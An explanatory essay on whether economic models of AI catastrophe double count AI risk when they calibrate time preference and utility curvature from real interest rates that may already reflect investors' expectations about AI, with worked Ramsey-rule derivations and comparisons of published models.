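# Calibrating AI catastrophe models to interest rates that may already reflect expectations about AI

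## Why interest rates are used to set preferences, and where the circle arises

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that greatly raises economic growth or threatens human survival. Economists have begun to model how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends on what AI can do and on people's preferences, namely how much they care about the future compared with the present, and how much they gain from becoming richer when they are already rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) found that his answer depended largely on the second of these preferences.

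Economists can't observe preferences directly, so they often infer them from interest rates and saving, which reflect how people trade the present against the future with their own money. But if investors already expect an AI boom or fear an AI catastrophe, those expectations may affect the interest rate, and a modeller who infers preferences from that rate would then mistake some of the effect of those expectations for preferences.

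### What a real interest rate is

An interest rate is the price of having money sooner. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example of borrowing £100 today at 3% and repaying £103 in a year, so a promise of £103 next year has a present value of £100. Some of that 3% may just make up for rising prices. If a basket of groceries costs £100 now and £102 next year, a lender who gets £103 back can buy only about 1% more groceries than she gave up. That 1% is the real interest rate, r, which is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation.

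Economists usually measure r using government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The American ones, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), date from 1997. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) prefers such bonds to the older method, which subtracts an estimate of expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond. That estimate can be badly off. In September 2023, a simple statistical rule would have projected the past year's 3.7% inflation forward, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the choice between them changes r by one percentage point. TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds, and their yields include some compensation for the risk that real rates will change, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think these distortions are not too large.

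A percentage point is large relative to real rates, which are low. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported in an earlier Effective Altruism Forum essay that the American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%.

A lending rate carries information about impatience because people adjust their saving to it. Someone who lends £100 for a year gives up £100 of spending now and gets a little more later. People save more if they find the rate generous, and save less or borrow if they find it too low, until saving one more pound is worth the same to them as spending it. At that point the rate equals the compensation they need for waiting. Firms' demand for funds also helps to set the rate, but savers adjust to it whatever sets it, and the modeller works backwards from that adjustment to estimate their impatience.

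### Three reasons to want the money now

Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which people discount future wellbeing only because it is later. Someone might pay a little extra to hear a concert this Friday rather than the same concert, with the same friends, a year from Friday. If nothing else differs between the two evenings, the extra payment reflects ρ.

Utility curvature, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. A £500 bonus does more for a trainee living on £20,000 than for the same person ten years later, living on £40,000. In the usual formula, the value of one more pound is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. Doubling consumption cuts that value to a half if γ is 1, to roughly a third if γ is 1.5, and to a quarter if γ is 2.

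The extinction hazard, δ, is the yearly probability that humanity ends. Someone with a prepaid voucher for a restaurant that may go out of business has a reason to eat there soon, however patient she is. The extinction hazard likewise gives people a reason to spend their savings sooner, because extinction would make every savings account worthless at once. Even a δ of 0.1% a year adds up to a nearly 10% chance of extinction over a century.

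The textbook formula combines ρ and γ. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption per head. To a saver, a pound next year is worth less than a pound today by ρ, because it comes later, and by a further γ times g, because she will be richer when she gets it. She is content to hold her savings when the interest just covers both:

r = ρ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. If the real interest rate is 2.75%, γ is 1.5 and growth is 1.5%, then growth accounts for 1.5 × 1.5% = 2.25% of the rate, leaving ρ = 2.75% − 2.25% = 0.5%.

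The Ramsey rule has no separate term δ for extinction hazard. Savers who think the world may end want a higher rate, but Chow and colleagues note that in this rule extinction risk appears as a higher ρ. Solving the rule for ρ therefore gives pure impatience plus whatever extinction hazard savers expected. The rule also assumes that savers know future growth for certain.

### How the climate debate led modellers to the market

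Descriptive calibration means choosing ρ and γ so that a model reproduces observed interest rates or saving. The alternative is to choose them on ethical grounds. The best-known dispute between the two approaches is about climate change. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a study led by the economist Nicholas Stern that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied within weeks.

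The Review held that people should not count for less because they are born later, and that the only acceptable reason to discount future wellbeing is that future people may never exist. It therefore discounted wellbeing by 0.1% a year, which the UK government described as an allowance for events that would end the human race. In the terms used here, δ is 0.1% and ρ is zero. The Review set γ at 1, the standard value in official British guidance. With its projected growth of 1.3% a year, the formula gives an overall discount rate of 1.4%.

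Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that these numbers are inconsistent with how people save. In his simple illustration, the return on capital is 5% and growth is 2%, so ρ must be 3% if γ is 1, and γ must be 2.5 if ρ is zero. The Review combined the low ρ with the low γ, which at 2% growth yields a return of about 2.1%, less than half the market return he assumed. People with such preferences would save far more than people actually do. When Nordhaus put the Review's discounting into his own climate model, DICE, the world's net saving rate almost doubled, which meant cutting current consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year.

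He also showed how much of the Review's conclusion came from this one choice, by running DICE three times and recording the best carbon price for 2005:

| Discounting of future wellbeing | γ | Carbon price, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year at first, declining slowly | 1 | $17.12 |
| 0.1% a year | 1 | $159 |
| 0.1% a year | 2.25 | $19.55 |

In the last run, Nordhaus kept the Review's near-zero discounting but raised γ until the model again matched observed growth, saving and returns. The carbon price fell almost all the way back. The market evidence had determined a combination of ρ and γ, but not their separate values. That hardly mattered for climate policy, but it matters much more for AI, because γ also determines how much an enormous rise in consumption is worth when survival is at stake.

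Some critics disputed the appeal to the market. *Discounting Nordhaus*, a critique from the standpoint of classical growth theory, argues that setting a social planner's preferences from market returns amounts to giving the planner the preferences of people who own capital. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure than they supposed about which interest rate to use instead. His doubt was reasonable, because Nordhaus's 5% is a return on capital in general, and a safe inflation-linked bond pays far less.

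Still, Nordhaus's complaint has force. A model whose inhabitants want to save twice as much as real people do is a poor description of real people, whatever its ethical merits. A market rate also lets modellers choose a number without first settling the ethical dispute. In 2006, they could treat that rate as roughly independent of the climate damage they wanted to evaluate. Even in the Review's high-damage scenario, average losses stayed below 1% of world output in 2050. Spread over the intervening decades, that lowers growth by about 0.02 percentage points a year, so climate change gave the buyer of a 30-year bond almost no reason to ask for a different rate.

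### The circle

AI, however, can affect the rate itself, at least if investors take the stronger claims about it seriously. People have less reason to save if they expect to become far richer or die soon. Either belief reduces the supply of lending and pushes real rates up. In a simple calibration in the essay by Chow and colleagues, with γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% if growth jumps from 2% to 30%. Much milder beliefs would still matter for a fit. An extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, if savers believed in it, would be as large as the entire ρ in the worked example above.

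The circle then goes as follows:

1. Investors form beliefs about AI and save more or less because of them, which moves real interest rates.
2. A modeller takes the observed rate, puts ordinary growth into the textbook formula, and solves for ρ or γ.
3. The modeller carries these values into a model of AI, adds AI-driven growth and extinction risk, and works out whether the gamble is worth taking.

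By this point, beliefs about AI have helped set the preferences the model uses to evaluate AI. The problem arises because the modeller leaves AI out when fitting the parameters but includes it when reaching a conclusion. The reasoning isn't strictly circular, since a modeller who knew what investors believed could include those beliefs in step 2 and recover the true preferences.

It is unclear whether step 1 is happening on any scale. Christensen and Rudebusch report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026) that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and that AI-driven productivity is one of the two most prominent explanations. They quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to raise firms' demand for capital and perhaps lower household saving, and who has modestly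 raised his own long-run estimate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has a view of AI that implies lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch's own tests gave the AI explanation little support. So the AI component of the rate, the part of an observed rate due to beliefs about AI, is uncertain in size and even in sign.

### Double counting and masking

Suppose that fear of extinction has pushed rates up. The textbook formula has no term for this fear, so fitting it to those rates gives a higher ρ, as if worried savers were impatient. If the modeller then adds an explicit extinction hazard from AI, the model includes the same danger twice. Double counting is letting beliefs about AI affect the fitted ρ or γ and then also modelling AI explicitly. Expectations of an AI boom can affect the fit too. If investors have pushed rates up because they expect faster growth, a modeller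 who holds ρ fixed and solves for γ using past growth will get too high a γ.

Masking is harder to notice. The rate reflects beliefs about AI, but the fit doesn't reveal them, because their effects cancel out or are mistaken for patience or curvature. The effects can cancel because hopes of growth and fears of extinction both raise rates, while greater uncertainty about future consumption can lower them by leading people to save as a precaution (Andrews and Farboodi, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2026). An investor could therefore hold dramatic views about AI and still accept an ordinary rate. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), an abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a model with unequal households in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but slightly lowers bond yields at every maturity. A modeller who fitted the textbook formula to those yields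 would infer that savers had become slightly more patient and see nothing unusual.

The two problems can occur together, since a belief mistaken for patience is hidden and is also counted again once the model includes AI. One can also occur without the other. If the effects of investors' beliefs cancel exactly, the fitted ρ is right by luck and nothing is counted twice, but the modeller may wrongly conclude that investors ignore AI. The effects stop cancelling as soon as one of the beliefs changes and the others do not.

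### Investors' beliefs, not the truth about AI

The size of the problem depends on what investors believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If AI were certain to transform the economy within ten years but no investor suspected it, the AI component of the interest rate would be zero, and a fit to that rate would be unaffected by AI. If investors had very high expectations of AI but it never transformed the economy, the rate would still have a large AI component, and the fit would be wrong.

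Chow and colleagues argued from the low long-term rates of 2022 that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. These are opposite conclusions for someone forecasting AI, but they are equivalent for someone calibrating a model, because in both cases investors' expectations about AI had little effect on the rate.

Asset prices reflect something like a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs, and enthusiasm among engineers may not affect the bond market. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) covers, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates. A modeller who shares those expectations therefore cannot correct a calibration by subtracting her own forecast from the observed rate. She needs to estimate what bond investors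 expected when they set the price, which may be quite different from what she expects.

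## Finding out where a model's discount parameters came from

The calibration is circular only if someone fitted ρ or γ to an interest rate that already reflected beliefs about AI. Values chosen another way may still be poor, but using them doesn't count AI twice. The first check is therefore to find the source of each value. The best-known models of AI catastrophe mostly use an assumed ρ and a γ from the range economists customarily use.

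How much a doubtful value matters depends on how it affects the model's results, and *The A.I. Dilemma* is the clearest example.

### Growth against extinction

Jones writes the wellbeing that a person gets in a year as a constant plus a curved term in consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The curved term measures what extra consumption is worth, and it becomes the logarithm of c when γ is 1. The constant ū makes life worth having. Jones sets the wellbeing of the dead at zero, and the curved term is negative when γ is above 1, so in that case people would prefer death to life without a positive ū.

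In the simpler of his two models, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is then proportional to the chance of survival times the wellbeing of the survivors:

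e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer makes survivors richer by g, which is worth g × c × u′(c) to them, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should stop when the two are equal, that is, when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates its current level from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one whole life. This value is about $10 million in the United States for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left to live. That is $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

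Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. Jones describes these values as illustrative and says he made up the δ. The right side is then 10. A year of life is worth 6 today, but it becomes worth more as people get richer, and society should run the AI until that value reaches 10. With γ at 1, this takes a 55-fold rise in consumption and 40 years of AI, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes a 57% rise in consumption and four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, the right side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

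Pure time preference, ρ, doesn't appear in the condition because everything happens at once and lasts for ever, so ρ multiplies the gains and the losses equally. This version of the model would therefore give the same answer even if the modeller's value for ρ were completely wrong.

### Why so much depends on γ

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling of ū. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth 6, then with γ at 2, ū has to be 7, since wellbeing today is 7 − 1 = 6. Infinite consumption would raise wellbeing to 7, an improvement of a sixth. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the improvement is about 8%. Few people would accept a high risk of death for gains that small. With γ at 1, there is no ceiling, and a large enough rise in consumption can justify almost any risk.

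Jones's richer model spreads growth over time, includes births and deaths, and replaces the yearly hazard with a single extinction risk at the moment society adopts AI. The tolerated risk, the largest one-time extinction probability worth accepting, is

tolerated risk = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

Without AI, he assumes 2% growth and 1% yearly mortality. He sets ρ minus the birth rate at 1%. The tolerated risks are then:

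| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The column for infinite consumption has a formula simple enough to do by hand. Write v for the value of a year of life and d for ρ minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate, here 2%. For γ above 1,

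tolerated risk = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g/d)

where g is growth without AI. With γ at 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. The 1/7 reflects the ceiling. The 1/2 is there because ordinary growth would carry people towards the ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner.

This time ρ matters, through d, but less than γ does. When Jones lowers ρ minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, the tolerated risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. Patient people have more to lose because they care more about the ordinary growth that extinction would cancel.

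Longer lives raise the tolerated risk, because extra years of life don't run into the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption. If AI also halves mortality, even people with γ at 3 should accept a risk of about one in four. A lower discount rate then raises the tolerated risk rather than lowering it. With infinite consumption and halved mortality, the tolerated risk at γ = 3 rises from 27% to 91% at the lower rate. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) still presents the contrast between log utility and higher γ as the main finding, and asks whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

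### What survival is worth

The constant ū comes from the value people put on their own lives, so beliefs about AI in the bond market can't affect it directly. It is still rough, partly because Jones spreads the $10 million evenly over 40 years. If people discount later years at 1%, the present year is worth about $305,000, and the ratio of that value to annual consumption rises from 6 to 7.6. His later work puts consumption at $56,000 per person instead of $40,000, which would lower the original ratio of 6 to about 4.5.

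In the later *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI as given and asks instead how much income people should give up to make it safer. In his baseline, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People should spend until the last dollar of consumption they give up is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones values a remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, again based on the $10 million figure. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

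Jones sets γ at 2 and discounts each year by a factor of 0.99, so ρ is about 1%. He gives no source for either value, but neither has much effect on the result. Solving his condition again with γ at 1 gives optimal spending of about 18% of GDP, and with γ at 3 about 14%. Raising ρ to 3% gives a little under 14%. The effects are small because he enters the value of a life directly, in years of consumption, so the calculation doesn't have to weigh an enormous boom against survival. γ only determines how much it hurts to give up part of today's income. The guesses about AI matter more. Jones ran ten million simulations with the danger, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

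The scale of wellbeing can also affect a model's results more than either discount parameter, as it does in Growiec and Prettner (2025), *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to allow an AI takeover, after which machines make the important decisions and the economy grows at 5% to 40% a year instead of 1.75%. Doom can come at once, if the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, or later, if its goals start out right but it can't correct them as circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner ask what probability of doom the planner should accept, without forecasting how likely either kind is.

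The paper's baseline sets γ to 1.5, ρ to 3% and growth after takeover to 30%. The planner then accepts a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the results table and closing discussion both give 0.28%.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner wants at least 196 years before it happens. The acceptable immediate risk rises to 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2.

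These numbers fall much faster than Jones's as γ rises. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level of consumption instead of using the value of a statistical life, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. They seem to have measured yearly consumption in dollars against a subsistence level of one dollar. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Redoing their baseline with Jones's value gives a tolerated risk of about 16%, more than fifty times theirs. The gap between the two models therefore comes mainly from how they value life, not from ρ or γ.

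### Tracing ρ and γ to their sources

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) did match a parameter to an interest rate, so their model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also belongs in the comparison. The paper studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be disastrous. It finds that adoption should be gradual, and that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is then more to lose in a disaster.

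| Model | ρ | γ | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, growth against extinction | 1% after subtracting the birth rate | 1 to 3 | ρ assumed; γ varied over a range common in macroeconomics |
| Jones, spending on safety | About 1% | 2 | Both assumed |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.2% to 5%, baseline 3% | 0.7 to 2, baseline 1.5 | ρ assumed; γ from published estimates |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | 4% | 0 | ρ chosen to give a safe rate of 4%; γ zero for simplicity |

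A discount parameter could have come from the authors' own fit to an interest rate, earlier macroeconomic work that used interest rates, the value people put on their lives, or an ethical argument. In the table, though, the most common entry is an assumption with no source.

The 4% is the only value of ρ here that its authors tied to an interest rate. Their planner is risk neutral (γ = 0), so under the Ramsey rule the interest rate r equals the discount rate ρ. This way of calibrating is the most exposed to beliefs about AI, because without a growth term, any hopes or fears reflected in the interest rate would all end up in ρ. But 4% is a round number that the authors don't attach to any particular bond or year, and it is well above recent yields on inflation-linked bonds. They could hardly have used the American 30-year real rate of 1.6% from the end of 2022, because their model only works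 if the new technology's growth rate is below ρ, and the two growth rates in their main example are 2.6% and 3.8%.

Papers usually take γ from earlier work. Jones appeals to a large macroeconomic literature that concentrates on values of 1 and above. He also favors values above 1 because, with γ at 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner cite three studies, one from 1988 and two from 2006. The 1988 study, by Robert Hall, compared the growth of American consumption with real interest rates over the twentieth century. Their γ therefore comes partly from interest rates, but investors set those rates before 1988, when there was no reason to think that transformative AI affected them. Hall also relied on how consumption responded to changes in rates, so even if the rates had included a constant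 AI component, it would have had little effect on his estimate.

Hall's study is free of expectations about AI, but it doesn't support the range of γ that Growiec and Prettner cite it for. Hall found that consumption growth hardly responded to interest rates. In the standard formula, a weak response means a high γ, well above 2, the top of their range.

Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set ū in both of his papers, but he has to get ρ and γ elsewhere. Unlike the Stern Review, none of the papers in the table chose ρ or γ on ethical grounds. Jones's run with less discounting comes closest, though he offers it as a test of what happens when people put more weight on the future. Growiec and Prettner call their exercise normative, yet they justify their planner's preferred γ with estimates of how individuals behave.

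### How common the problem is

None of the four models takes ρ or γ from a recent interest rate, so the best-known work on AI catastrophe does not double count in the strict sense. However, several of the models' numbers have no source.

Putting the assumed values into the Ramsey rule with ordinary growth gives an interest rate that can be compared with today's bond yields. Jones's ρ of 1% and γ of 2, with 2% growth, give 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. The Growiec and Prettner baseline gives 3% + 1.5 × 1.75%, or about 5.6%. Both are close to the 5% return on capital that Nordhaus used in 2006, but neither is near the yield on a safe inflation-linked bond. To match the 1.6% yield of late 2022 with Jones's γ and the same growth, ρ would have to be −2.4%.

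Because of that gap, a reader who finds the assumed values arbitrary might reasonably want to replace them with something observed, most obviously the current real rate. Growiec and Prettner make this easy by reporting results for a grid of discount rates, from which a reader can pick the column that seems to fit the market. But they also note that ρ may reflect several motives, including the fear of human extinction. The calibration could therefore become circular if a reader takes ρ from the market and keeps the paper's explicit takeover risk, because that risk could be counted twice, which Growiec and Prettner avoided.

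## Deriving how expectations of AI enter a real interest rate

The Ramsey rule leaves out extinction and uncertainty about growth, so it can't show how much investors' beliefs about AI affect an interest rate. A fuller formula, which takes only a few lines to derive, shows that even a substantial chance of an AI boom raises a long-term rate much less than the extra growth would suggest.

### From one saver's choice to the pricing equation

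Suppose a saver is deciding whether to lend one more pound for t years at the real interest rate r. To keep the algebra short, assume interest compounds continuously, so she gets back e^(rt) pounds.

Lending costs her a pound of spending today, which is worth u′(c₀) to her, where c₀ is her consumption now. Each pound she gets back will be worth u′(c_t), the value of one more unit of consumption in t years. She discounts that value by e^(−ρt) because it comes later, and by e^(−δt), the probability that humanity still exists. She doesn't know what c_t will be, so she averages u′(c_t) over the futures in which people survive, giving each the weight she thinks it deserves. If E stands for that average, she is content with her saving when

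u′(c₀) = e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) × E[u′(c_t)]

In the usual formula u′(c) is c^(−γ). Substituting this, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the exact pricing equation:

r = ρ + δ − (1/t) × ln E[(c_t/c₀)^(−γ)]

The last term contains everything she believes about future consumption. If she is certain that consumption will grow at a rate g, c_t/c₀ is e^(gt) and the last term is γg. The result is the Ramsey rule with the extinction hazard as a separate term.

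Now suppose she is unsure about next year's growth, and her beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean g and standard deviation σ. The average of e^(−γ × growth) is then e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²), a standard property of that distribution, so

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Impatience, the danger of extinction and the prospect of being richer all raise the rate, so the first three terms are positive. Uncertainty lowers it. Suppose her future consumption is equally likely to be 20% above or below today's. With γ at 1.5, an extra pound is worth 24% less to her in the good case but 40% more in the bad one, so on average it is worth 8% more than if her consumption were certain not to change. She therefore saves as a precaution and accepts a lower rate.

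For ordinary ups and downs, this last term is tiny, lowering the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points when γ is 1.5 and σ is 2%. Uncertainty about the lasting growth rate matters more, because a mistake about it accumulates every year. In the version that Andrews and Farboodi derive for uncertain AI-driven growth, the term grows in proportion to the horizon. If the saver is unsure of the lasting growth rate by one percentage point, the effect is 0.01 points on a one-year loan and 0.34 points on a 30-year bond.

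Readers checking these formulas against the literature will find σ defined in two ways. Chow and colleagues use it for 1/γ in their 2023 paper, but for γ itself in their earlier forum essay.

### Why extinction and abundance look alike

In the pricing equation, expecting an AI boom raises g and expecting an AI catastrophe raises δ, so Chow and colleagues predict that either belief would push real rates up. They define the boom as growth above 30% a year and the catastrophe as human extinction.

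The argument doesn't depend on the single typical saver assumed above. Chow and colleagues also examine models in which people can't insure against losing their income, and others in which each generation saves only for its own old age. Interest rates tend to be lower in the first kind, because people who can't insure themselves save more, but faster growth and a higher risk of death still raise the rate.

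Leaving firms out of the derivation doesn't undermine it either. If AI makes investment more profitable, firms compete for funds and rates rise. Savers then postpone some consumption, so consumption grows faster, and the higher rate appears in the equation as a higher γg. Andrews and Farboodi mention a possible exception. When investment is uncertain and hard to reverse, good news about future productivity can lead firms to delay investing, which reduces their demand for funds now.

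The theory applies only to long-term rates. Over a few years, wages and prices adjust slowly, and a central bank that sets a high rate slows the economy, so high rates can coincide with low growth.

Extinction and abundance both raise rates by nearly the same amount, which adds to the difficulty. With growth of 1.5% a year, consumption rises by 57% in 30 years, and with γ at 1.5 an extra pound is then worth 51% of its value today, before any discount for impatience. With growth of 10% a year, consumption rises twentyfold, and an extra pound is worth about 1%. After extinction, it is worth nothing. A bond's price depends on the average of these values across possible futures, which hardly changes when one of them falls from 1% to zero.

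Andrews and Farboodi make the equivalence exact with a model in which, after some random date, owning assets no longer affects anyone's wellbeing, either because everyone is dead or because everyone can consume without limit. Bond prices depend on how likely that date is to arrive before the bond pays, but not on what happens afterwards. If only the probability of reaching that date changes, the prices of any two assets that pay out at the same time change by the same percentage. Comparing an inflation-linked bond with an ordinary one can therefore show whether some other belief has changed too, but not whether investors expect extinction or unlimited consumption.

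Share prices are not much help. Extinction makes shares worthless, but as Chow and colleagues point out, a boom doesn't necessarily make them more valuable, because it increases dividends but reduces the value of each pound paid. With γ at 1.5, a dividend due in 30 years that grows in line with consumption is worth 80% of the same dividend paid today if growth is 1.5% a year, and 22% if growth is 10%. The boom would raise its value only if γ were below 1.

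A model of AI catastrophe is meant to weigh a possible economic boom against possible extinction, but we can't tell from a bond price whether investors expect the boom or the extinction.

### Why average growth gives the wrong rate

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI raises growth from 1.5% to 10% a year for the next 30 years, and an 80% chance that growth stays at 1.5%. Let γ be 1.5. Putting average growth into the formula would overstate the rise in the interest rate. Average growth is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.2%, which is 1.7 points above normal, so this method gives a rise of 1.5 × 1.7 = 2.55 points.

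The exact equation gives a much smaller rise, because it averages the value of an extra pound, not the growth rate. If the boom happens, an extra pound in 30 years is worth e^(−1.5 × 0.085 × 30) = e^(−3.825), or about 2%, of what it would be worth without the boom. The rise in the 30-year rate is therefore

−ln(0.8 + 0.2e^(−3.825)) / 30 = 0.73 percentage points

A 20% chance of extinction by year 30 would replace the 2% with zero, which gives −ln(0.8)/30, or 0.74 points. A 10% chance of each also gives about 0.74. Impatience and any other extinction hazard add to the rate separately, so these figures do not depend on ρ.

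The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. All the figures are percentage points added to a 30-year rate.

| Probability | Boom, using average growth | Boom, exact | Extinction by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 2.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.38 | 2.24 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 11.48 | 7.08 | 7.68 |
| 100% | 12.75 | 12.75 | No finite rate |

The two methods agree only when the boom is certain. Otherwise the saver has to plan for the case where it never comes, because that is when she will need the money. A 20% chance of a boom can't raise the 30-year rate by more than 0.74 percentage points, however fast the boom is. Raising boom growth from 10% to 30% a year adds only about 0.02 percentage points.

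The result also depends surprisingly little on γ. Calculating from average growth would give a rise of 1.7 points with γ at 1 and 5.1 points with γ at 3, but the exact figures are 0.68 and 0.74.

Including the uncertainty term, −½γ²σ², makes the mistake worse. In this example the standard deviation of the lasting growth rate is 3.4 points. Over 30 years the term comes to −3.9 points, which turns a rise of 2.55 points into a fall of 1.35. This happens because a bell curve is symmetrical, so fitting one to these beliefs makes a collapse as likely as a boom, although the worst that investors in the example expect is normal growth. When beliefs consist of a few very different scenarios, a modeller has to use the exact equation and add up the scenarios one by one.

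Averaging causes little error over short periods, because a year of fast growth doesn't make people much richer. With the same beliefs, the exact rise is 2.42 points for a one-year loan, 1.56 for a ten-year bond and 0.73 for a 30-year bond. These figures assume that the boom, if it comes, starts at once. If it could start only in year 20, the one-year and ten-year rates wouldn't change, and the 30-year rate would rise by 0.52 points.

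### Bad outcomes that people survive

In the example, uncertainty shrinks the boom's effect on the rate but doesn't reverse it. Chow and colleagues explain that it can't if AI might raise consumption and can't lower it. An extra future pound is then worth less in some futures and no more in any of them, so the rate has to rise. The rate can fall only if some people expect AI to make them poorer and expect to be alive when it does.

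A small chance of economic decline can cancel almost all of the boom's effect on the rate. Suppose savers still see a 20% chance of a boom, but also a 5% chance that their consumption shrinks by 2% a year because AI takes their jobs or wrecks the economy. After 30 years of that decline, they would be consuming 45% less than today, and an extra pound would be worth almost five times what it would be worth after normal growth. Adding this possibility lowers the AI component of the 30-year rate from 0.73 points to 0.01. A modeller who looked only at the rate would see almost no sign that these savers expect upheaval with a probability of 25%.

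Economists who study rare disasters have long used this mechanism. In Robert Barro's 2006 work, which Andrews and Farboodi refer to, consumption may collapse while safe assets keep paying. Those payments are especially valuable in a collapse, so investors accept a low return on the assets. The result depends on the bond continuing to pay through the disaster. If the government defaulted or stopped compensating its creditors for inflation, investors would lose much of their reason to hold its bonds.

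*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. In its model, a sudden advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, in which the household can't invest. The household buys publicly traded AI shares as partial insurance, and if such an advance has a 1% chance each year, those shares have roughly twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares.

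AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface, in which Chen warns of minor mathematical errors and one incorrect proposition. But the mechanism is easy to check by hand, and it extends from shares to bonds. Chen sets γ at 4, so after a 25% fall in consumption an extra pound is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times as much as before. If a safe bond still pays after such a fall, a 1% yearly chance of one lowers the bond's rate by about 2.1 points. With γ at 1.5, the rate falls by about 0.5 points.

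Chen also allows some of these events to end in extinction, which offsets the demand for insurance because no one would be alive to collect the payout. For a bond, the two effects cancel when about 68% of the events kill everyone if γ is 4, or about 35% if γ is 1.5. The net effect on the rate therefore depends on what share of these events investors expect to end in extinction, which is hard to find out.

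It is also debatable how many investors expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues think unequal gains would dampen the rise in rates, but not by much, because rich people have the most influence on asset prices and their wish to spend sooner should prevail. They also argue that growth of 30% a year would have to bring benefits across the whole economy. That argument is weaker for milder booms, such as Chen's example, in which total consumption rises by half but the typical household still loses.

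### New goods that keep money useful

The pricing equation assumes that being richer makes an extra pound less useful. But much of the benefit of growth comes from things that earlier generations couldn't buy. A rich person in 1900 might have had little use for another carriage, but might have paid a great deal for antibiotics. If AI produces enough new things worth having, people could become far richer and still value an extra pound highly.

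Chow and colleagues credit Philip Trammell, an economist, with showing that new goods can keep the value of extra consumption high forever. Expected growth would then give people no reason to save less. Nicholas Decker goes further in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If goods keep the same price but become much better, as televisions have, a pound buys more enjoyment later than now. People would want to save more, so interest rates could fall as AI approached.

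The growth figures already include part of Decker's effect, because statisticians try to count better quality as a lower price. But those figures may be a poor guide to wellbeing when what people buy changes completely. Trammell explains that measured consumption growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. This average is reliable only under narrow conditions, including that everyone has the same tastes.

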